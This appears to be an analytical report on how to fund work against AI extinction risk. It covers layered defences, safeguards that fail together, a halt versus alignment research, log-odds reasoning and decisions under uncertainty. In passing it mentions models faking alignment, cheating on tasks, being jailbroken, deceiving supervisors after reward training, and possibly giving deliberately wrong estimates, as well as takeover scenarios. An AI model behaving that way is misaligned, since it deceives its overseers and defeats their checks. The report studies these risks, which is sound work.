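Several backups together form a layered defence. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) worked out how to divide money between three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe for humanity to recover. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so its chance of causing extinction is the product of the chances that it gets past each layer, given that it got past the earlier ones.

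Halving any of these three chances halves the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which one their money can halve the most times. Funders compare proportional decreases in the chance of failure here because the layers' chances of failure multiply. With requirements, they compare proportional increases in the chance of success, since those are the chances that multiply.

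The two rules imply opposite choices about where to make an improvement of a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose a danger gets past prevention with probability 0.5, past response with probability 0.9 and past resilience with probability 0.2, so the probability of extinction is 0.09. Lowering just one of these probabilities by 0.1 reduces the probability of extinction by 0.018 for prevention, 0.01 for response and 0.045 for resilience. The improvement helps most when made to resilience, the strongest layer, whereas among requirements it would help most when made to the weakest. A funder who mistakes backups for requirements will therefore spend money on the wrong one.

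Some layers are not worth funding. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a catastrophe caused by a large asteroid strike will almost certainly become global, and that nobody can do much to stop it from spreading. They would instead fund finding and deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food production. For dangers that every layer has a decent chance of stopping, they recommend dividing a large budget among all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. With a small budget, it can be right to fund only one.

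Their analysis leaves out side effects of one layer on another. They give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which could slow the search for a treatment.

### Safeguards that fail together

The product formula for layers remains correct when the layers share weaknesses, because each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed. But it is a mistake to use failure rates that were measured for each layer separately. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme case. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same conditions.

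Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a model that pretends to be aligned. Three techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all of their weaknesses:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones;
- a variant in which an AI does the rating;
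- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

Pairing debate with representation engineering looked more promising. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. By the paper's scoring, both fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations, but at least one of them withstands each of the other conditions. Nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

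Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones with common weaknesses. For example, suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second safeguard also fails 10% of the time, but fails in 90% of the cases where the first does, both fail 9% of the time. If the second instead fails half the time, but independently of the first, both fail 5% of the time.

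Their scores are judgements, which they call exploratory, and not all are consistent. They mark iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but write elsewhere in the paper that it may be prone to both. A funder also can't tell from a list of shared weaknesses how often two techniques would fail together, since some of the conditions for failure may be rare.

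Simpler safeguards do fail together in tests. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Failures were positively correlated in all 15 measurable pairs of defences, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 71% of the association between such defences comes from how hard it is to get each behaviour out of the undefended model. Another filter may therefore add less protection than its own success rate suggests, because it will tend to fail on the requests that already defeat the others.

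Using AI to check AI adds to the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification. Many of the programs failed in the same ways. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

In the earlier choice between a backup and a required measure, the backup added 0.048 because it worked in 5% of the cases in which the main plan had failed. The best required measure added 0.02, so the backup is better only if it works in more than about 2.1% of those cases. A backup that works 5% of the time overall, but mostly when the main plan works too, could easily fall below that threshold.

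### Alignment research or an international halt

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to spend money and effort on alignment research or on campaigning for an international halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a halt. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.

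Under one proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Several well-known models already exceed the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable.

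Scher and colleagues call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" of the risk that misaligned AI takes over. They argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, because developers have not yet stopped today's models from cheating on tasks or being jailbroken, which should be easier. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June 2026, also says no technical solution is in sight.

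They also consider less demanding plans. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. Having AI do the alignment research would require early systems that are either already aligned or controllable enough to do useful work. They consider each possibility unlikely. Better defences might arrive after the attacks they are meant to stop. They point out that even a 10% chance of extinction is hundreds of times higher than the risks that lead governments to regulate nuclear power strictly.

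Alignment research would still be needed during a halt. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only when conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could mean that the field has solved alignment problems consistently for several years and that experts agree on methods for superintelligence. On their account, safe superintelligence requires both a halt and successful research, so the ranking rule for requirements applies.

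Suppose the chance of a lasting halt is 0.02 and the chance of solving alignment during one is 0.5. A campaign that adds 0.002 to the first would raise the overall chance of success by 10%, from 0.01 to 0.011. Research would have to add 0.05 to the second, 25 times as much, to achieve the same improvement. This is a strong argument for funding the campaign, unless money can't raise the chance of a halt.

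Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency. The outlook has improved since they wrote. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported in September 2026 that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk, had called for a slowdown. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, noted that a British bill would prohibit superintelligence and that two members of the US Congress had announced similar legislation. But a slowdown is much less than a halt, and none of these steps commits China. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months.

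The best reply from those who favour technical work is to accept most of this but doubt that a halt would come soon enough or last long enough. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks a wiser civilisation would restrain AI considerably, and supports building the means to stop. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. Carlsmith's main practical worry is that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips, so any computing power not covered by an agreement becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

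Scher and colleagues report that, in the past, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After ten more years at that rate, a capability that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^19, far below their monitoring threshold. They would therefore also ban the research behind this decline, but the halt would then last only as long as the research ban holds.

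Others expect a halt to last only a limited time, even if it starts well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, from July 2026, presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly control AI development. The forecasters assume that about 1.5% of existing chips stay hidden, and calculate that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement might collapse sooner, as arms control treaties have. The two countries therefore use the time to do alignment research in guarded data centres, using AI as capable as the best human experts. Scher and colleagues would instead halt development before AI could automate AI research.

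If a halt is temporary, alignment research has to succeed before it ends. Carlsmith argues that unless a global halt is fully effective for a long time, countries will soon need both continuing safety research and a way to approve the next step. Approval is hard to arrange, because countries would probably have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge each other's systems.

Greenblatt (2025) quantifies the technical side's view in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimating that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7%, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, to 75%, with almost no effort. Greenblatt nevertheless recommends working mainly on two cases with little political will. In one, the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety. In the other, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power.

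On these figures, international cooperation is very valuable but not required, since a safe outcome has at least a 25% chance without it. The formula for measures that help but are not required therefore applies. If the chance of safety is 93% with cooperation and 25% without it, each percentage point added to the chance of cooperation raises the chance of safety by 0.68 percentage points.

The value of cooperation varies only about twofold across a wide range of starting estimates of the chance of safety. In the lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, put the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can, though he added that no quantitative model supports any particular number. If the chance of safety is 0.5 instead of 0.25, each point of cooperation is worth 0.43. For a pessimist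 who puts that chance at 0.05, each point is worth 0.88.

The two views differ far more if they include different estimates of how well a halt would work. If a halt collapsed early and raised the chance of safety only from 0.5 to 0.6, each percentage point added to the chance of a halt would raise the chance of safety by 0.10 percentage points. Neither view determines how much a million dollars would add to the chance of a halt, or to the chance that research succeeds without one, and estimates of those amounts could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

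| Estimate | Those who put a halt first | Those who put technical work first |
|---|---|---|
| Research, p: it succeeds in time | Very low without a halt | Moderate, especially if AI does much of the work |
| Research, q: the rest holds | Low, because developers are racing | Depends on the leading company; p × q is at least 0.25 for Greenblatt |
| Research, Δ: what more effort adds | Little before superintelligence arrives | Most where political will is low |
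| Halt, p: it starts and lasts | Low now, but could rise once leaders understand the danger | Low, and shorter-lived as algorithms improve |
| Halt, q: the rest holds | Good, given decades | 0.93 in Greenblatt's best case, lower if the halt is short |
| Halt, Δ: what more effort adds | Enough to justify early steps now | Small for a full halt, larger for the ability to stop later |

The forum post *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* tries to compare the costs of the two options. It assumes that alignment progress grows in proportion to the time available but more slowly with the number of researchers. It estimates that delaying superintelligence long enough to double the available time would cost AI companies about $5 trillion, and that raising alignment spending from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion a year would produce the same progress.

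The sums date from about 2024, and the comparison is too favourable to research for two reasons. The field probably couldn't use eight times as much money at once. Also, the $5,000 billion is a cost to the companies. A government weighing the interests of the whole country should count it, but for a donor to a campaign, c is only the cost of the campaign.

The value of a safe outcome can also differ between the two. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably end the investment boom and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues want a temporary halt, but anyone who expects it to become permanent should give it a lower V.

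The chance of a halt also affects which alignment research is worth funding. Suppose a slow project would add 0.10 to the chance of safety if there is a halt and nothing otherwise, while a quick one would add 0.01 only if there is no halt. If the chance of a halt is 5%, the expected gain is 0.005 from the slow project and 0.0095 from the quick one. At 20%, it is 0.02 from the slow project and 0.008 from the quick one.

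## When overall success looks very unlikely

Some people who work on AI safety think humanity will almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe. They think P, the chance that the whole plan succeeds, is so small that even doubling it seems to make no difference. Whether they should still invest in a required measure depends on how far additional effort raises the probability of success, and on how sure they can be that P is that small.

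### Odds, log odds and the logistic curve

The *odds* of success are the chance of success, P, divided by the chance of failure, 1 − P. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, and a one-in-a-million chance means odds of about 1,000,000 to 1 against. *Log odds* are the logarithm of the odds. They are zero when P is 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the log odds. In base 2, that amount is 1, or one *bit*.

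Suppose each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log odds. A graph of P against effort is then an S-shaped *logistic curve*, steep in the middle and nearly flat when success is very unlikely or almost certain. Its slope is proportional to P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5, about 0.13 when P is 0.15, and about 0.000001 when P is one in a million.

A curve of roughly this shape also arises when nobody knows how hard a task is. If people succeed once their total effort exceeds the difficulty, and the difficulty probably lies in some middle range, extra effort is most likely to turn failure into success when total effort is already in that range.

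*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applied the idea to an imaginary company that has raised $100 million to build drones that trade goods in poor countries. Its boss has given no thought to how an attacker might trick the drones into handing over money. An investor pleads with a security expert to help anyway, because raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. Tactful advice might make success five times as likely, which would improve the odds from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1 against, a rise in probability from 0.0001% to 0.0005%.

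The same advice would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%. The starting odds are 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176. Multiplying by five gives odds of 0.882, which is a probability of 0.882 / 1.882, or about 0.47.

| Chance before | Chance after the odds rise fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
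| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

The gain at 15% is about 80,000 times the gain at one in a million. The expert therefore recommends giving up on the company and, if possible, getting someone who takes security seriously to start another.

Nobody has measured such a curve for AI safety, and the dialogue claims only that success probabilities often follow one. The curve also fits a whole plan better than a single required measure. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.3, P is 0.15. A perfect measure (p = 1) would raise P only to 0.30, which multiplies the odds by 2.4. To reach 47%, someone would also have to improve the chances of meeting the remaining requirements.

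### Dying with dignity

In an April 2022 post, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the same curve to support what looks like the opposite advice. The post announced a new "Death With Dignity" strategy for the institute. It was published on April Fools' Day and left unclear how much of it was a joke, but *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, reported that Yudkowsky had made nearly all the same points on other days.

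Yudkowsky argued that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people struggle to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". He therefore proposed measuring progress by the log odds of survival, and half-seriously called this measure dignity. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds about one bit. A fivefold improvement in the odds adds 2.3 bits, whether the chance starts at one in a million or 15%.

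The 2017 advice was to abandon a hopeless project, while the 2022 advice was to keep improving one. The advice differs because an investor can back another drone company, but humanity has no alternative. An individual funder can still spend the money on something else.

Yudkowsky valued small gains partly because the pessimists might be wrong about something fundamental, in a way that makes the problem easier. Humanity could exploit that luck only if people had already done the research, understood the danger and put themselves in a position to act. He did not expect such luck. When engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they feared and rarely flies better than they hoped.

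Counting in bits also shows that the value of doubling the odds depends on how many other doublings people achieve. If the odds of survival start at one in a million, twenty projects that each double them would raise the chance of survival to about 51%. Cancelling any one project would reduce it to 34%, a loss of 17 percentage points. With only ten such projects, the chance would reach 0.1%, and cancelling one would lower it by 0.05 percentage points.

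For a required measure, the count in bits doesn't account for q. Increasing p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds about one bit whether q is 0.3 or 0.0003, but it raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.015 in the first case and 0.000015 in the second.

### Assuming that the plan will work

In the post, Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a scheme can work on the grounds that everyone dies anyway if it can't. He objected that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes five, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 1 in 100,000. He argued that if expected value ever did justify staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

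The post added that such schemes take resources from efforts that make sense in the world as it appears to be, and that they often do harm because their inventors have a ready excuse for ignoring objections. It also said that in a field this unforgiving, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working actually has no chance. That last claim is a judgement about the field and isn't based on a count of past schemes.

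A required measure has value only in the worlds where the remaining requirements hold, so its value there should be multiplied by q, the probability that they hold. It is a mistake to treat q as 1. Suppose a scheme would add 0.20 to the chance of safety if a certain assumption is true, and the assumption has a 1% chance of being true. The scheme's expected gain is 0.002, so a modest measure that adds 0.005 without the assumption is better. Anyone who takes the assumption for granted will compare 0.20 with 0.005 and choose the scheme.

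### Where log odds and probability disagree

Most pessimists are not certain where on the curve the world lies. Suppose a funder gives a 10% probability to a hopeful world, where the chance of a safe outcome is 15%, and a 90% probability to a near-hopeless one, where that chance is one in a million. Improving the odds fivefold in both worlds adds 0.10 × 31.9 percentage points from the hopeful world and 0.90 × 0.0004 from the other. The total is about 3.2 points, of which the near-hopeless world contributes about one part in 9,000.

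The next table compares three projects by their expected gain in probability and by their average gain in bits.

| Project | Expected gain in percentage points | Average gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the odds fivefold in both worlds | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| Improves the odds fivefold in the hopeful world only | 3.19 | 0.23 |
| Improves the odds a hundredfold in the near-hopeless world only | 0.009 | 5.98 |

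The project for the near-hopeless world is easily the best of the three by average bits, but hundreds of times worse than either of the others by probability. A funder who wants a safe outcome should go by probability, because a hundredfold improvement does little good if it still leaves a 99.99% chance of disaster.

The calculation multiplies the gain in the hopeful world by that world's 10% probability, so concentrating on it is not the mistake Yudkowsky warned against. Even at a probability of 0.1%, the hopeful world would supply about 80 times as much of the gain as the near-hopeless one.

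The two measures conflict only if the funder works out the log odds in each world and then averages them. If the funder works out the overall chance first and then takes its log odds, projects rank exactly as they do by probability, because a higher chance always has higher log odds. A commenter on the 2022 post illustrated the conflict with a choice between a sure 0.5% chance of survival and an even gamble between 0.1% and 1%. The gamble gives the higher overall chance, 0.55%, but its average log odds correspond to about 0.32%, so averaging log odds favours the sure 0.5%. The commenter added that someone who maximised average log odds might refuse to learn which world they were in, because finding out would lower their expected score.

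Yudkowsky replied that probability is the long-run goal and log odds are a short-run score. A bettor who expects many more bets stakes only part of the bankroll each time, and turns down a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the bankroll and a 49% chance of wiping it out. Likewise, people can sensibly aim to multiply the odds if they expect more chances to do so later and no chance of a large gain in one step. The commenter doubted that a consistent person could expect this. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, so anyone who expects a string of gains should already be more hopeful.

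### Playing to your outs

The reply to the 2022 post accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but rejected its name, which suggests terminally ill patients who have accepted death. It took an alternative name from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which cards, known as *outs*, could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. The player knows defeat is likely but does not play merely to delay it.

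This is close to the convenient assumptions in the previous argument, but the reply tried to distinguish the two. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right. Working on one of them is legitimate, even when the others are unlikely, if humanity can't survive without it. Assuming that a favourite scheme will succeed is different, because there may be other routes to survival.

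That describes well when to work on a required measure, and it makes the test of necessity from the start of this report more important. But whether to pay for the measure still depends on whether q is above the break-even completion probability.

Commenters objected that people facing AI, unlike card players, don't know their outs. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and a person who plays only to the outs they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. One commenter said that if the best hope is for the next few turns to go less badly than expected, sound general play is better than betting on a particular card. Another said that a plan that does great damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so the slogan could do net harm even if it misled only a few readers. The post's author admitted to knowing of no outs, and was working on things that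 an out might require.

### Whether the outlook is that bad

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disputed in 2023 that success is very unlikely. He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with "minimal dignity", meaning that the groups devoted to the danger stop growing and produce no surprising insights. On this view, the world is in the part of the logistic curve where the outcome could go many ways and each improvement helps most, rather than at the bottom.

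Karnofsky described how luck could be enough. Aligning AI of roughly human ability might be easy, or easy enough that simple precautions would work, such as having AIs check one another for dangers. Developers could then put many safe AIs to work. These AIs might find an alignment method that also works for stronger systems, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict controls, or fix so many security flaws that even very capable AIs could be contained.

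Three main objections apply. AI might quickly surpass human ability before anyone has safe human-level systems to help, human-level ability might itself bring dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned AIs might be able to do more harm than many aligned ones could prevent. Karnofsky thought each less than 50% likely to be right. But together they could still make failure likely. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, the chance that at least one is right would be 78%. That would still leave a 22% chance that none is right, which is more than the 10% Karnofsky claimed.

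The sketch is out of date in one respect. In 2023 the leading models learned almost everything by predicting text and very little by trial and error with rewards. Karnofsky found this reassuring, because training with rewards can teach a model to deceive its supervisors. Developers have since made much more use of rewards, as Karnofsky expected.

Karnofsky called parts of the argument hand-wavy and offered no measurements, but the argument needs to establish very little. For P anywhere between 10% and 90%, the slope of the curve is between 0.09 and 0.25, so people who disagree widely within that range should still agree on the value of extra effort to within a factor of three. Greenblatt's and Christiano's estimates of the chance of safety, from 25% upwards, also fall in this range. The answer changes much only if we are nearly certain that P is tiny, and neither side has strong enough evidence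 for that.

People with these two outlooks also favour different work. Karnofsky observed that those who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value only gaining time and finding brilliant researchers. Those who place the world on the steep part of the curve will also fund monitoring, standards, computer security and good relations with regulators.

### How much of the work is done

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tried to judge how hard alignment is from the effort that earlier problems took. It began with a scale drawn by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and the mathematical problem P versus NP, to impossible.

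The author had AI models make rough estimates of the person-years behind each. For the steam engine, the estimate covered only work on safety.

| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 |

The post then compares alignment with the other fields after a similar amount of work. Steam engineers reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870, when safety valves and most of the theory of heat already existed, and 10,000 in the 1880s, when the job was nearly done. Rocket engineers reached both totals between 1945 and 1950, when they had the German V-2 and designs for its successors. The post judges alignment to be less advanced than steam safety was at that stage but more advanced than rocketry, so it places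 alignment's difficulty between the two.

It guesses that the work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% without the laborious checking at the end. One reason is that language models easily grasp human values, which researchers once feared they would have to write out by hand. Another is that researchers can now build deliberately misaligned models and practise on them while they are still too weak to be dangerous.

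The field has been growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, the total work done will be two and a half times as large in five years, which would raise it from 10% or 20% of what is needed to 25% or 50%. If growth rose to 50% a year, the total would be four times as large, or 40% to 80% of what is needed. The faster growth would be decisive only if superintelligence arrives after the field would finish at the faster rate but before it would finish at the present one. That period is between 7.5 and 12.6 years from now if the work is 10% done, and between 5.7 and 8.8 years if it is 20% done.

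The result is no more reliable than its least certain step, the judgement that alignment looks more advanced than rocketry did in 1950. The post calls the 10–20% a gut feeling. The person-year figures are also uncertain. Claude and ChatGPT gave such different estimates for AI safety that some of their ranges did not overlap, and the author wondered whether one of the models was deliberately giving wrong estimates.

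The post also concedes that the method fails if alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough that extra staff cannot speed up, in which case most of the work so far might prove useless. A forum commenter objected that engineers could learn from each exploding boiler, whereas the hard part of alignment may be that nobody gets a second try. An earlier post, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that even an easy problem could end in disaster, because methods that work on today's models might not work on a superintelligence, and developers could fail to apply the ones that do.

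The share of work done also isn't a probability of success, which depends on how much time is left. A field that is 20% finished may have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe if it has already arrived, but a very good chance if it is decades away. The estimate also covers only alignment, not whether developers would use the results, so it is relevant to p for alignment research but leaves that part of q unknown.

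### The dispute over tiny probabilities

Even if a funder is convinced that P is tiny, the expected value of a small improvement can exceed its cost if V is large enough. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that the funder should therefore pay for it. Their standard example is *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for money and promises to use magic to repay it with a huge reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, its expected value exceeds the cost.

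In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people who follow expected value in such cases will very probably end up poor for no good reason. Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* also supports rounding them down, but because evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome. In the drone example, no evidence could distinguish odds of 1,000,000:1 from odds of 200,000:1.

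Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise rule for rounding tiny probabilities down to zero either still recommends some of the long shots it was meant to rule out or leads to circular preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why every position on small chances of enormous rewards is uncomfortable. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the probability of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

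Any theory of how to value such gambles must therefore have at least one of three awkward features:

- *Recklessness* means that for any sure gain and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- *Timidity* means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity* means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

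Beckstead and Thomas focus on the problems with the first two. Reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and they rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite certainty. Timid theories require extreme caution, and they can make the right choice depend on events in distant places and times that nobody can affect.

Philosophers also call recklessness *fanaticism*. Hayden Wilkinson defends it by arguing that people who reject it must sometimes rank one option above another while knowing that they would reverse the ranking after learning more, whatever they learned. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines this argument, known as the Indology argument, and the one about distant events.

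Tarsney (2023) proves in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can avoid fanaticism in every case without giving up one of three hard-to-deny principles, such as that preferences should not run in circles. But Tarsney does not conclude that fanaticism is required, because it may be rationally permissible to have no settled preference between a safe bet and a long shot.

### When the dispute affects safety spending

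Much of this dispute does not affect ordinary safety decisions. The $5 million test from the earlier example breaks even when q is 0.10, and no one has proposed a threshold high enough to treat that probability as zero.

A small effect on P is also different from a bet on a tiny probability. Tarsney compares spending on extinction risks with voting. Each candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and one ballot shifts that chance slightly. Similarly, survival and extinction both have a substantial probability whatever one donor does, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes would ignore neither. Tarsney also shows that two well-known theories designed to limit the influence of long shots can justify as much spending on such shifts as expected value theory does.

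The answer changes for people who care about the difference they themselves make. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) considers the objection that each person's effect on extinction is small enough to ignore. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Kosonen replies with the example of an asteroid that many cheap defences could stop together, though each alone has only a very small chance. If everyone ignored small chances, nobody would launch anything and the asteroid would hit. People should therefore consider the probability that they make a difference collectively.

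Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, assuming that the risk is 0.1% and the spending removes 1% of it. Whether this is negligible depends on the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, which would rule it out, but it is above Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768. If the risk is 5%, which the summary gives as the median expert estimate, the cut would be 1 in 2,000, above both thresholds. A $10 million grant on its own would account for a hundredth of that cut, or 1 in 200,000, which is below both.

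A commenter on the summary doubted that collective probabilities could justify the grant. The commenter argued that someone who judges actions only by their effects on welfare should compare the options open to them, and that a single donor can't choose what everyone else does. The objection is fair, but it counts equally against ignoring small differences. A hundred grants of $10 million together have the same effect as $1 billion, so a rule that values each grant at zero gives the wrong total.

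The dispute matters most to someone who is sure that P is about one in a million, because a safe outcome is then the improbable event. Raising that chance fivefold adds four in a million. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, this increase is worth $40 to each person, or about $13.6 billion to a country of 340 million. A funder who agrees on every fact but follows Monton's rule, with either historical threshold, would value it at nothing.

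Few funders are in that position. If the hopeful world has a 10% probability, the overall chance of a safe outcome is 1.5%, which is 150 times Buffon's threshold. A safe outcome would be unlikely enough to ignore only if the probability of the hopeful world were below about 1 in 1,500.

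## Deciding without a credible probability of success

The comparison between a hopeful world and a near-hopeless one worked because the funder could give each a probability, but many funders can't. A careful funder might say only that the chance of developers acting on a bad test result and finding a remedy is between 0 and 40%, and decline to call any part of that range more likely than another. That funder still has to decide, because declining to fund the work is also a decision.

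### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under *risk*, people know the probabilities, as with dice or a large pool of insured drivers. Under *uncertainty*, the evidence is too weak to support precise probabilities. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) describes our ignorance of the long-run effects of our actions in this way.

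Economists often call the second situation *ambiguity*. Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard illustration in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies a probability below one third and the second implies one above it.

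With the urn, everyone at least agrees on what could happen. *Deep uncertainty* means that no single probability distribution over outcomes, or no single model of them, can be defended. The dispute over a halt to AI development is an example. The two sides assign different probabilities to the same requirements, and they also disagree about what the requirements are, because some think alignment research could succeed without a halt and others think it could not.

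### One investment under several rules

Suppose an investment costs 5 and returns 100 × q. Here 100 is the value of Δ × V, and q is the completion probability, which could be anything from 0 to 0.4. The investment breaks even if q is 0.05, loses 5 if q is 0, and gains 35 if q is 0.4.

| Rule | What it compares | Invest | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst net result | −5 | 0 | Do nothing |
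| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 5 | 35 | Invest |
| Expected value, if q averages 0.2 | Average net result | 15 | 0 | Invest |
| A set of probabilities | Range of average results | −5 to 35 | 0 | Either |

*Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, means choosing the option whose worst result is best. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler extended it to people who hold a set of probability distributions instead of one. Their rule, derived from a short list of axioms about preferences, rates each option by its lowest expected value across the set. It fits the bets people usually make on Ellsberg's urn, but it doesn't help our funder because the lowest average q in the set is still 0.

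Maximin is a particularly poor rule for required measures. If q could be 0, the worst case for any such measure is that the money is spent and disaster happens anyway, so maximin would reject it even at a price of one dollar. Backups can do better under this rule. Suppose a safe outcome is worth 100, the main plan's chance of success is between 0 and 0.4, and a backup costing 5 works in 10% of the cases where the main plan fails. The backup's expected value is then between 6 and 10, more than its cost even in the worst case. A funder who adopts maximin out of caution has therefore largely decided in advance to prefer backups to required measures.

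Leonard Savage proposed a less pessimistic rule, minimax regret, in 1951. *Regret* is how much less a choice yields than the best choice would have yielded in the same state of the world. If q turns out to be 0, a funder who invested has a regret of 5, the amount lost. If q turns out to be 0.4, a funder who did nothing has a regret of 35, the gain missed. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, so the funder invests.

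The result depends heavily on the top of the range. If q could be at most 0.08, the maximum regret from doing nothing would be only 3, and the funder would decline. When the return rises linearly with q, as here, the rule favors funding only if the midpoint of the range is above the break-even point. A range starting at 0 therefore has to extend past 0.10. The funder can apply the rule without a probability but still needs a defensible upper limit, which people who disagree about AI also dispute.

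Charles Manski applied minimax regret in 2004 to choosing treatments from limited trial data, and later showed that it often favours dividing a population between treatments. It also favours partial funding here, if the investment can be divided. Funding a share f of the investment gives a regret of 5f if q is 0 and 35 × (1 − f) if q is 0.4. These are equal when f is 0.875, which reduces the largest regret from 5 under full funding to about 4.4.

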